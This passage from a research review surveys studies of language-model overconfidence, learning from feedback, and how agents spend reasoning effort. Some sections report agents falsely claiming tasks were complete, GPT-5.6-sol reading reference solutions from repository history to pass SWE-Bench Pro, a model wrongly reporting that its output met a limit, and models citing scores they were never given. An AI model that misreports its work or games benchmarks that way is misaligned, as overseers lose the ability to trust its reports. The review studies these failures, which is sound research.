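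This aversion is hard to interpret because three different causes would produce the same decisions. The model was instructed to maximise profit, which calls for a cut-off of 50% if its estimates are accurate, but also to decline any job it wasn't confident about. A high cut-off could come from that second instruction, from an aversion to losses, or from the model allowing for its stated percentages being too high. Whatever the reason, high cut-offs partly offset the inflated estimates.

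Most sequences contained both successes and failures, so the experiment tests learning from mixed feedback, but not from feedback that leaves unclear whether a result reflects the model's ability or its surroundings. The models received clear feedback on whether their code was correct, and instructions that accepting a job and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". They had little reason to blame the tests, and nobody asked them whether they did. Some of the 193 tasks that every model failed may have had faulty tests.

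### Four ways of failing to learn

A model that stays overconfident after a series of failures may have gone wrong in any of four ways:

- It did not notice the feedback. Replacing the results with random ones would then make no difference to what it does.
- It noticed the feedback but kept its self-estimate.
- It lowered all its self-estimates by about the same amount. The overconfidence gap shrinks, but discrimination does not improve.
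- It revised its self-estimates but went on acting as before.

A clearer report of the results might help a model that overlooked them, but it would not help one that read them and did not change its self-assessment.

### Overlooking the results

Agents often miss evidence of failure that they could easily check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined cases in which an agent said it had completed a task but the state of the software showed it had not. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly announce completion. Agents would read data, change nothing, and then report that the work was done. The false reports were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after very little exploration.

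Randomizing results tests more directly whether models learn from them. Gupta and colleagues (2025) had open-source models choose a series of biological and chemical experiments, and found that the models did no worse when the researchers shuffled the outcomes. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and reports the opposite problem in five newer models. These models proposed batches of experiments on seven datasets, seeing the results of each batch before proposing the next. Their goals included improving a protein and finding the best conditions for a reaction. The researchers inferred each model's beliefs about the best options from its written reasoning and the experiments it chose.

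Their test relies on the fact that a rational learner cannot predict whether the next result will raise or lower its estimate. If it expected a rise, it would raise the estimate immediately. The models failed this test in a consistent direction. Their estimates for options they strongly favoured tended to fall after the next batch, which means they had given too much weight to the data they had just seen. The largest changes came after the first batch. This happened on every dataset where the researchers could measure it, whether or not the instructions used the chemicals' real names.

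Recent models therefore do respond to results, at least when a prompt states them clearly. But this experiment tested beliefs about chemicals and proteins, and a model that revises those too quickly may still be too slow to revise beliefs about its own ability.

### Keeping the self-estimate

Debates give good reason to think that models can process opposing evidence and still become more confident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 debates among ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and after writing each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side could win, so the average should always have been 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. By the end, both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

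The debaters cannot simply have overlooked their opponents, because the rules required each rebuttal to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. Uneven information is also unlikely to explain the rise in confidence. Each model rated its chances before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had read one of its own speeches and none of its opponent's at the first estimate, and three of its own and two of its opponent's at the last. Its information was therefore most one-sided at the start, when confidence was lowest.

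Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, and average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the instructions stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence began at 50% and still rose to 57.1%. The debaters received no verdicts between rounds, so the experiment is better evidence of how models respond to counterarguments than of how they respond to defeats.

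In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models built block structures from written instructions. After each attempt, they learned whether the structure was correct, saw a picture of the intended one, and rated their certainty. In a pilot, Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 built about as accurately as the other models but gave the highest certainty ratings throughout. The researchers dropped both from the main experiment because their confidence did not change with the conditions. Studies that exclude such models will make models in general look more responsive than they are.

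*Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* reports a test of two models, Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B, on geometry problems with diagrams. Over four rounds, one version of the procedure carried forward the answers in which the model had been most confident, and the other carried forward its correct answers. The two versions showed no measurable difference in accuracy, calibration or confidence on wrong answers. Confidence on wrong answers was 0.70 for Claude Haiku and 0.94 for Pixtral, though the two models were almost equally accurate. However, the set of correct answers contained no failures, so it could hardly teach a model that it fails more often than it expects.

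### Lowering every estimate alike

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, showed models a full record of their own overconfidence. Each model first played a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence in each answer. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a correct answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then placed a replay of the game before each question in three other tests. For every round, the replay listed the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer, the score, and whether the model had so far been overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

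The complete method, which also asked the model to reason step by step, cut average calibration error by 58%. Tests of each component separately show that most of this came from the reasoning:

| Average of four models | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Replay only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
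| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning reduced the error largely by making more answers correct. The replay reduced the error by 0.032 on its own and by 0.036 when added to reasoning. The replay's effect on discrimination was inconsistent. Without reasoning, it raised AUROC for two models and lowered it for the other two. When added to reasoning, it slightly lowered the average AUROC.

The correction was also far too small where the models were most overconfident. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 12% of school mathematics problems correctly. Judging from its calibration errors, the replay reduced its average confidence only from about 96% to about 89%.

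The models may have responded to the general message that they were overconfident more than to the detailed record. A game of ten rounds worked about as well as one of 50, and 100 rounds made Llama's calibration worse on one benchmark. Changing the scoring rule changed average calibration error by only 0.011. Under the alternative rule, a model gained or lost points in proportion to its confidence. This does not reward honest estimates, although Fang and colleagues say it does. A model with a 60% chance of being right would maximise its expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed. If the models had been using their scores to learn how to earn more points, calibration error should have differed much more between the two rules.

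Training a model on its outcomes can improve its self-assessment more than putting a record of them in the prompt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a 7-billion-parameter agent rewarded for how well its confidence at each step matched the final result. Its AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85 on recorded runs of an online shopping task, and from 0.52 to 0.68 and 0.58 to 0.72 on two text-based games. Some of the improvement came from tracking how long a run had lasted, since long runs usually fail. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored higher than the trained agent on both games. After the author removed the influence of those two features, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.81 on the shopping task and 0.63 and 0.68 on the games, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5.

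This ability may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers trained three models to predict their own accuracy on some kinds of visual task and tested them on other kinds. The models learned their overall level of accuracy, but they learned no more about which new kinds of task were hard for them than they could have learned from another model's results. The agent in the shopping and game experiments, by contrast, was predicting its success at the kinds of task it had trained on. The two studies suggest that a model can learn from outcomes to recognise familiar difficulties, but that it mostly applies a general correction to its predictions on new kinds of task.

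### Acting as before

Barkan and colleagues' models did not show the last failure, since their decisions changed more than their estimates did. Wang and colleagues' tests, described earlier, provide the clearest evidence that models can doubt their answers and still act as if they didn't. In those tests, models kept answering questions even when the penalty for a wrong answer was far too high for their stated confidence.

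Other studies did not measure self-estimates, but found that behaviour barely changed after failure. In Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Feedback Friction* (2025), models had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, a second model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the solution. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off, below what the models would have achieved if they had used all the feedback. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong.

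Models improved much more when they received detailed explanations than when they were told only that an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the competition problems with explanations and about 47% without them. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence as the reason models resisted correction, so such resistance shouldn't be taken as a sign of it. The resistance also persisted in later models. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns of hard reasoning and programming problems.

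Models can also stick to one option when it is no better than the other. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models and people chose repeatedly between two options that were equally likely to pay out. People split their choices about evenly. At settings that made the models' output nearly deterministic, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. This rigidity didn't lower their expected payoff, because the options were equally good. It also depended on how randomly the models' output was sampled. In a version where one option was better, more random sampling raised Gemini's rate of switching after a loss from 1% to 51%.

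Language models may not follow their own plans to explore. Akke and colleagues found that models mentioned exploring new options in 92% of their written plans, but then proposed experiments close to ones already in the record. The models explored more when the researchers removed the record from the prompt, which suggests that past results influenced their proposals even when their plans called for something new.

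More feedback can make decisions worse. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) had small models steer an agent to a goal on a grid. On the simplest grid, Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 98% of attempts with basic instructions, and in 95% when it also received reasoning instructions and reports of its moves and rewards. When the prompt added the model's own summary of its strategy, success fell to 33%, below the 44% achieved with random moves. A second small model did not show the same sharp drop on this grid.

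### People compared with models

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and models to predict their scores before a task and estimate them again afterwards. The participants received the correct answers in a short practice round but not in the main task, so the second estimate shows what they learned from doing the task itself. The tasks included identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches and answering 22 trivia questions.

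| | Average score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

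Only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations after the sketches. After the trivia quiz, both Claude models' estimates became more accurate, while people's average estimate moved further from their score. Carnegie Mellon University's press article about the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reported that only the people appeared able to adjust, which is true of the sketches but not of the quiz. In a third task, with trivia about a university, Claude Haiku 3.5 improved again, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from slight underconfidence to overconfidence. Neither people nor models reliably learned about their own performance just from doing the tasks.

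Gemini also failed to use the practice round when predicting its results on the sketches. It later identified about 5% of them, and at that rate it would have had about an 80% chance of missing all five practice sketches, if they were equally difficult. Even after seeing the correct answers to those five, it predicted that it would identify half of the next 20.

These models are old by current standards, and the prompts gave them only a few practice results. The comparison does not show whether people would learn faster than models over a long series of successes and failures. People in Götte and Kozakiewicz's guessing game were also slow to revise their opinions of themselves.

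### Misleading and conflicting feedback

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) varied the reliability of an agent's feedback. Agents answered questions by searching an imitation of Wikipedia. The instructions and available actions stayed the same, and only the search results changed. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores, out of 100, on questions that require several facts. The scores measure how many words its answers shared with the correct ones.

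| Search results | Score |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 44.8 |
| Misleading at first, then accurate | 39.1 |
| None | 22.3 |
| On the right topic but wrong | 9.5 |
| Text from the wrong pages | 4.7 |

Persistent misleading feedback was much worse than no feedback. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with accurate results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with text from the wrong pages, so it abandoned answers it could have given from memory. A faulty calculator had the same effect on Qwen, which solved 83% of mathematics problems with a working calculator, 52% in the fallback condition and 14% with the faulty one.

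The agents could recover from conflicting feedback if accurate results arrived later. But corrupting only Qwen's first search still caused much of the damage. GPT-4o handled one bad result well but not a long series of them. Telling the agents to be sceptical helped only a little. A simple statistical model used features of the first search, such as how many words the question and the result had in common, to predict which of Qwen's runs would fail, with an AUROC of about 0.80.

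Feedback from people can also be unreliable. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that misleading comments from a user can make a model's confidence less accurate as a conversation continues.

The agents in these experiments trusted their surroundings too much, whereas an overconfident agent in the theory of misguided learning underrates its surroundings. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues corrupted the evidence that agents used to form an answer, and never told them whether the answer was right. An agent that believes a false search result might still blame an unfair grader when it learns that it has failed.

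## How language models allocate effort

An agent that misjudges its chances of success may keep working on a task it cannot do, or fail to hand off work that a teammate would do better. To find out whether language models waste effort in this way, researchers need a measure of effort, but the usual measures often give conflicting results.

### Measuring effort

Most studies count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) counts the tokens a model uses in reasoning before it answers, and calls this a coarse proxy for effort. Agents read more tokens than they write. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on SWE-bench Verified, where the model reads the whole record of its run again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over 10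 steps and 210,000 over 20 steps, nearly four times as many.

Measuring effort in money gives a different result, because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. Each token Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote cost about 80 times as much as a token it reread, though rereading still made up the largest part of the bill.

Researchers can also record an agent's decisions, such as how many tool calls it makes, whether it delegates, and when it stops or switches to something else. Decisions are easier than totals to relate to beliefs, because researchers can compare a decision to stop with the agent's self-estimate at that moment.

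Many reasoning models let the user choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, before a task starts, but the agent still decides how many steps to take. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times per task, compared with 5.4 times at the low setting, and cost 4.58 times as much.

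Models are also bad at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let agents inspect a repository and run commands, then asked them how many tokens they would need to fix a problem in it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated what it would need. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

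Underestimating costs is a separate error from overconfidence, though it can do similar harm. Suppose an agent correctly believes that it has an 80% chance of completing a job worth $2. If it expects to spend $1, it will accept the job, anticipating an average profit of 60 cents. If it then spends $2, it loses 40 cents on average.

### What higher settings buy

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort settings with the same tasks and instructions. The four benchmarks were 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 terminal tasks and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The models attempted each mathematics problem ten times and each science question four times at every setting, but attempted each terminal or software task only once.

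Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort settings. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, solved 49% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at the low setting and 71% at the highest one tested. But higher settings also cost more, even on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On those tasks, a model's average cost at its most expensive setting was up to 42 times that at its least expensive, though most increases were much smaller. GPT-5.6-sol's cost on such tasks at the highest setting was about 2.5 times its cost at the low setting on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times on SWE-Bench Pro.

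When a model succeeds at a task, the result does not show whether it would also have succeeded with less reasoning, so results are ambiguous feedback about effort as well as ability. For this reason, Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary.

More effort sometimes coincided with worse results. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 terminal tasks at its second-highest effort setting and 73 at its highest. At the highest setting, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. With one run per task, this is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time.

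Sun and colleagues also analysed results from DeepSWE, a software benchmark of 113 tasks, each run four times at every effort setting. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed. Each time effort rose by a level, every model still failed at least one task it had solved at the level below, and Claude Sonnet 5's total fell from 90 solved tasks to 85 between two of its settings. These failures were about as common as chance would produce, so they do not show that extra effort made the models worse at those tasks.

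Some of the extra effort went into finding existing answers. SWE-Bench Pro's original repositories contain the reference solution in their history, and GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at the low effort setting and 75% at the highest. Its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59.1% at both. Kimi K3 still improved without the history, from 54.5% to 70.5%.

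### Letting the model choose its setting

Sun and colleagues next tested whether models could choose a suitable setting for themselves. Each model read the task description and picked a setting before starting work. The researchers told the model that longer thinking costs more and is useless on easy tasks, and asked it to pick the lowest setting it believed would solve the task.

The models' choices were not consistently cheaper or more successful than random ones. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks both when it chose its own settings and when they were random, and its own choices cost 3.1% less.

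An overconfident model would tend to choose too little effort because it would expect to succeed anyway. The comparison with random choices instead tests whether a model can tell which tasks need more effort. A model could choose the right amount of effort on average and still fail this test. No model could have got a perfect score, because luck decided some of the single runs.

### Escalating after a failure

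A simple rule did better, in which the agent starts at the lowest reasoning setting and makes a fresh attempt at the highest if an external check finds that it failed. Sun and colleagues calculated this rule's results from their existing runs. The table compares its Terminal-Bench results with those from always using the highest setting.

| | Success at highest setting | Success with escalation | Change in cost |
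|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

All eight models solved more terminal tasks under this rule, but four cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88%. On the other three benchmarks, the median saving ranged from 15.5% to 41.5%. Counting the user's waiting time as a cost, at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, increases GPT-5.6-terra's saving on the terminal tasks from 4.8% to 19.5%.

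The success rates are higher partly because the rule counts a task as solved if either attempt passes, so it can never do worse than the high-effort run alone. Sun and colleagues used the repeated DeepSWE runs to separate the benefit of changing the effort setting from the benefit of a second attempt. In each case below, the agent tries again only if its first attempt fails, and costs are averages per task.

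| | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% for $1.69 | 76.8% for $3.80 | 79.9% for $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% for $3.81 | 59.0% for $10.99 | 64.2% for $17.61 |

Starting at low effort saves money, but two attempts at high effort solve more tasks.

The rule works only if something reliably detects failure. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks at low effort, and a second attempt at high effort would solve half of the remaining 40. With a perfect check, the agent retries only those 40 and ends with 80 tasks solved.

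Now suppose the check accepts 10 of the 40 wrong solutions and rejects 10 of the 60 correct ones. The agent still makes 40 second attempts. It solves 15 of the 30 tasks it had failed, and perhaps 9 of the 10 it had already solved. Adding the 50 correct solutions that the check accepted gives 74, six fewer than with the perfect check for the same effort. If a test rejects every possible solution, the agent will always use high effort and never benefit from it.

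An agent cannot avoid the problem by checking its own work, because an overconfident agent would seldom escalate. For example, the reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study greatly overrated the finished patches they checked. More effort doesn't always improve self-checking. On a terminal task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol reported in its highest-effort run that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it did not. The model's low-effort run passed the same task.

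### Answering or delegating

An agent can also save effort by handing a task to someone else. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses this choice to study models' confidence without asking them for a probability. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a simulated teammate.

Before the game, each model answered all the questions by itself, so Ackerman knew which ones it could get right. The prompt then showed it a first phase of 50 different questions, with its own answers and whether the teammate had answered each one correctly. The prompt did not include the model's own score. The model could judge the teammate from this record but had to judge its own chances on each new question in some other way.

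Seventeen models played the game with science and general knowledge questions, each set in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Many models were more likely to answer questions they had previously gotten right and to delegate those they had gotten wrong. The correlation was weak, at most 0.3 after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length.

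A second measure used the probabilities that a model had originally assigned to the possible answers. Models tended to delegate more when those probabilities were spread more evenly, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Their decisions therefore followed their uncertainty more closely than their errors. One reason is that the uncertainty was a mediocre predictor of errors, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

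Models also relied on misleading clues. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have scored alone. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every question correctly. Overconfidence does not explain this well, because even a model that estimates its own chance of being right at 95% should pass the question to a teammate that is always right. The models may have predicted that the teammate's record would not continue, or training may have made them less likely to delegate. Ackerman favours the second explanation because OpenAI's models showed a bias towards answering in all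 but one of their tests.

An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, draws the same distinction between a model's confidence and its threshold for answering. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate and could pass instead, which suggests that misjudging the teammate did not cause the bias. A high threshold can hide a model's overconfidence, and a low one can make a model look overconfident even when it judges its chances correctly.

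The game has an advantage over asking models for a probability: in most cases, their decisions followed their original uncertainty more closely, and visible signs of difficulty less closely, than the confidence they stated when Ackerman asked for it. The reasons they gave were also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choice by citing its score in the first phase, which it had never been told. It put that score at 22%, 64% and 36% in different explanations, and the figure often supported the decision it was about to make.

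### Persisting with a goal

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested when models give up a goal. It used a game designed for people, in which the player fills a net with one kind of animal, either crab, octopus or fish. Each turn offers a different amount of each animal. The player can add more of the animal already in the net, or switch to a better offer and lose everything collected so far. The amounts change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so switching is often worth the loss.

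The researchers ran five models 40 times each and compared them with people from the original experiment. They calculated how much more valuable switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This indifference point is zero for a perfect player and positive for one who persists too long.

| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose best offer when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
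| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, switched too readily. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse offers when it switched.

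Persistence in this game is not evidence of overconfidence. Filling a net takes no skill, and the player can see every offer, so there is no skill for the player to overrate. A player might be too hopeful that offers for the current animal will improve, but that is a belief about the game, not about the player's own ability. Attachment to past progress, or a habit of repeating the last choice, would also make a player persist.

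Habit is a plausible explanation for a related result. Molinaro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play a different game through a web browser, where it chose a potion and tried to find its recipe. The recipes never changed, and the game clearly showed whether each attempt had worked. GPT-5.4 still tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked, and its median success rate was zero. The browser may have caused some of the difficulty, since GPT-5 tended to repeat successful recipes in a text version.

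### Whether overconfidence is the cause

An agent may work too long because it expects to succeed, is following a habit, is responding to the wording of its instructions, or is ignoring the resources it uses. Its total effort could be the same in each case.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies a decision that helps separate these causes. An agent makes a prediction, then either acts on it or refers the case to a person. If a mistake is five times as bad as taking up the person's time, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least 80%. Suppose its real chance is 70% and it acts anyway. Overconfidence explains the decision to act if the agent believed its chance was 90%, but not if it correctly believed 70%.

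Researchers can test each explanation by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The agent's self-estimate | It escalates more when the estimate falls below 80% |
| Habit | The self-estimate or the costs | It goes on as before |
| Prompt wording | The wording, with the same facts | Its decisions change |
| Cost blindness | The cost of a mistake or of help | Its decisions stay the same |

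More than one cause can operate at once. In *Act or Escalate?*, models were miscalibrated and also differed in how readily they escalated. Models trained on worked examples of the reasoning made nearly optimal decisions across different costs and wordings, including on kinds of decisions that were not in the training data.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating these causes in agents performing tasks. Seven agents answered questions using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. Each agent could take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. The researchers asked the agent whether the latest result was useful and how likely it was to succeed if it continued or if it answered now. They asked these questions in copies of the conversation so that they would not affect the run.

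The agents judged 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer no more than 7% of questions. The agents usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer all of them, it got 114 right.

Overconfidence explains little of the models' tendency to continue instead of answering. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated them. Llama answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering.

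Changes to the prompt had large effects. When the instructions stated a limit of eight actions, the small models tended to answer on the eighth. When the limit doubled to 16, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their searches, but did not get more answers right. A penalty of 0.05 per search, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, did not make them stop earlier. The penalty led Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer almost every question, whatever it had found.

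The researchers then changed the surrounding software so that after five useless results in a row, the model could only answer. Average success across all the patterns of tool failure they tested rose for every model, though Claude Sonnet 5's gain was not statistically significant.

When the tool failed throughout, every model did better under this rule, including Search-R1, which was trained specifically to search, and Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 40% to 51%. The agents already had the judgments they needed but were not acting on them. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose own decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, so the failure may be less severe in stronger models.

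Habit may also explain some of the effort that coding agents waste. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight models failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The models that used the most tokens on the failed tasks also used the most on the solved ones, and runs that used more tokens involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Overconfident agents would also be slow to abandon tasks they were failing, but the study did not measure self-estimates during the work, so it could not show whether the agents expected to succeed.

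The most direct test would change an agent's confidence while keeping its task, ability and incentives the same. Kumaran and colleagues did this for single questions by altering Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence most and on 7% when they raised it most. They attributed about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The method doesn't fully isolate confidence. They chose which pattern of activity to alter by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which that preference was slight, so the pattern may also include a general tendency to answer.

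The same method could test an agent partway through a long job. If overconfidence is wasting its effort, lowering its self-estimate to match its real success rate should make it abandon or delegate more of the tasks it would have failed, and the effort saved should be worth more than any successes it gives up. If it instead stops earlier on every task, the experiment shows that confidence affects effort, but not that overconfidence caused the waste.

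## Whether misguided learning occurs in language models

Misguided learning could explain how a language model behaves only if several things are true of the model and its task:

1. The model overestimates its ability.
2. Its results depend both on its ability and on an external factor that it does not know.
3. Poor results do not correct its self-estimate.
4. It blames the external factor for them.
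5. It changes its actions to fit that explanation.
6. The task is one in which such changes lower its results.

The first four are enough for misguided learning, and self-defeating learning needs all six. Researchers have studied each of them in language models, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and tasks.

### Overconfidence and ambiguous results

The evidence for overconfidence is strong. Most of the models described earlier overestimated their chances of success, though a few, such as Claude Opus 5, did not. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate with all three. However, the theory assumes an agent that is certain of its inflated estimate of its ability, and these studies measured how high the estimates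 were but not how firmly the models held them.

There is also good evidence that an agent's results depend on things it cannot see. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 tests that had both passed and failed for no apparent reason, and identified a cause from the test code and logs for only 36. One test failed 44 times and passed three times on the same version of a program because it was waiting for price data from a live application. An agent whose patch was checked with that test would nearly always see a failure unrelated to the patch.

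Further tests can often show what caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the same patch with a different agent setup or environment to see whether it still fails. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates a similar check. After a failure, it builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the surroundings, then tests whether the agent repeats the mistake. Human reviewers accepted 90% of its descriptions of what had gone wrong. An agent that ran such checks on itself would be much less prone to misguided learning.

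The hidden cause must also persist, so that the agent can form a belief about it, and it must affect which action is best. The share of faulty tests in a repository meets both conditions, but a single network failure does not.

Evidence is mixed on whether models correct their self-estimates after poor results. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with job offers, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, while GPT-4.1 barely changed them. The type of feedback probably matters. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that run code partly limit confidence because they return error messages, while web searches inflate it because they nearly always return something, whether or not it supports the answer. Models therefore seem able to revise their self-estimates, but slowly, like the people in the laboratory experiments.

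### Blaming circumstances or oneself

Psychologists call the tendency to blame one's own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their faults "actor–observer asymmetry". Li, Wu and colleagues looked for it in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026). They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks whose cause was open to debate. In half of them an agent worked for a person, and in the other half it followed another agent's instructions. In one record, an agent was asked to "clean up the code" and deleted 12 lines. The failure could be blamed on the vague request or on the agent for not asking what it meant.

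Six models judged every record twice, once with a prompt that presented the work as the model's own and once with a prompt that presented it as another agent's. Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or something outside it. The table shows the percentage of failures each model blamed on something outside the agent, calculated from the published results.

| | For a person, own work | For a person, another's work | For an agent, own work | For an agent, another's work |
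|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 | 57 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 63 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 4 | 61 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 8 | 68 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 39 |

Every model blamed outside causes more often when the prompt said that the work was its own. For every model except Qwen3-4B, it mattered more whether the other party was a person or another agent. When the other party was a person, all six models usually blamed the agent, even when the prompt said that they were that agent. When the other party was another agent, all six usually blamed outside causes for their own failures, but as reviewers they still usually blamed the agent under review. Training may have taught models to defer to users, so a model that readily blames a planner might never blame its user. These results do not show how readily models would blame an automatic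 test, which is neither a person nor an agent.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's role affects whom it blames, but weak evidence of misguided learning. The records had no right answer, so blaming circumstances was not necessarily a mistake. The models had not done the work and had no expectations that the results could disappoint. Li and colleagues also did not measure confidence, which causes the blame in the theory. A model could show the same asymmetry because it had learned from human writing how people talk about their own failures.

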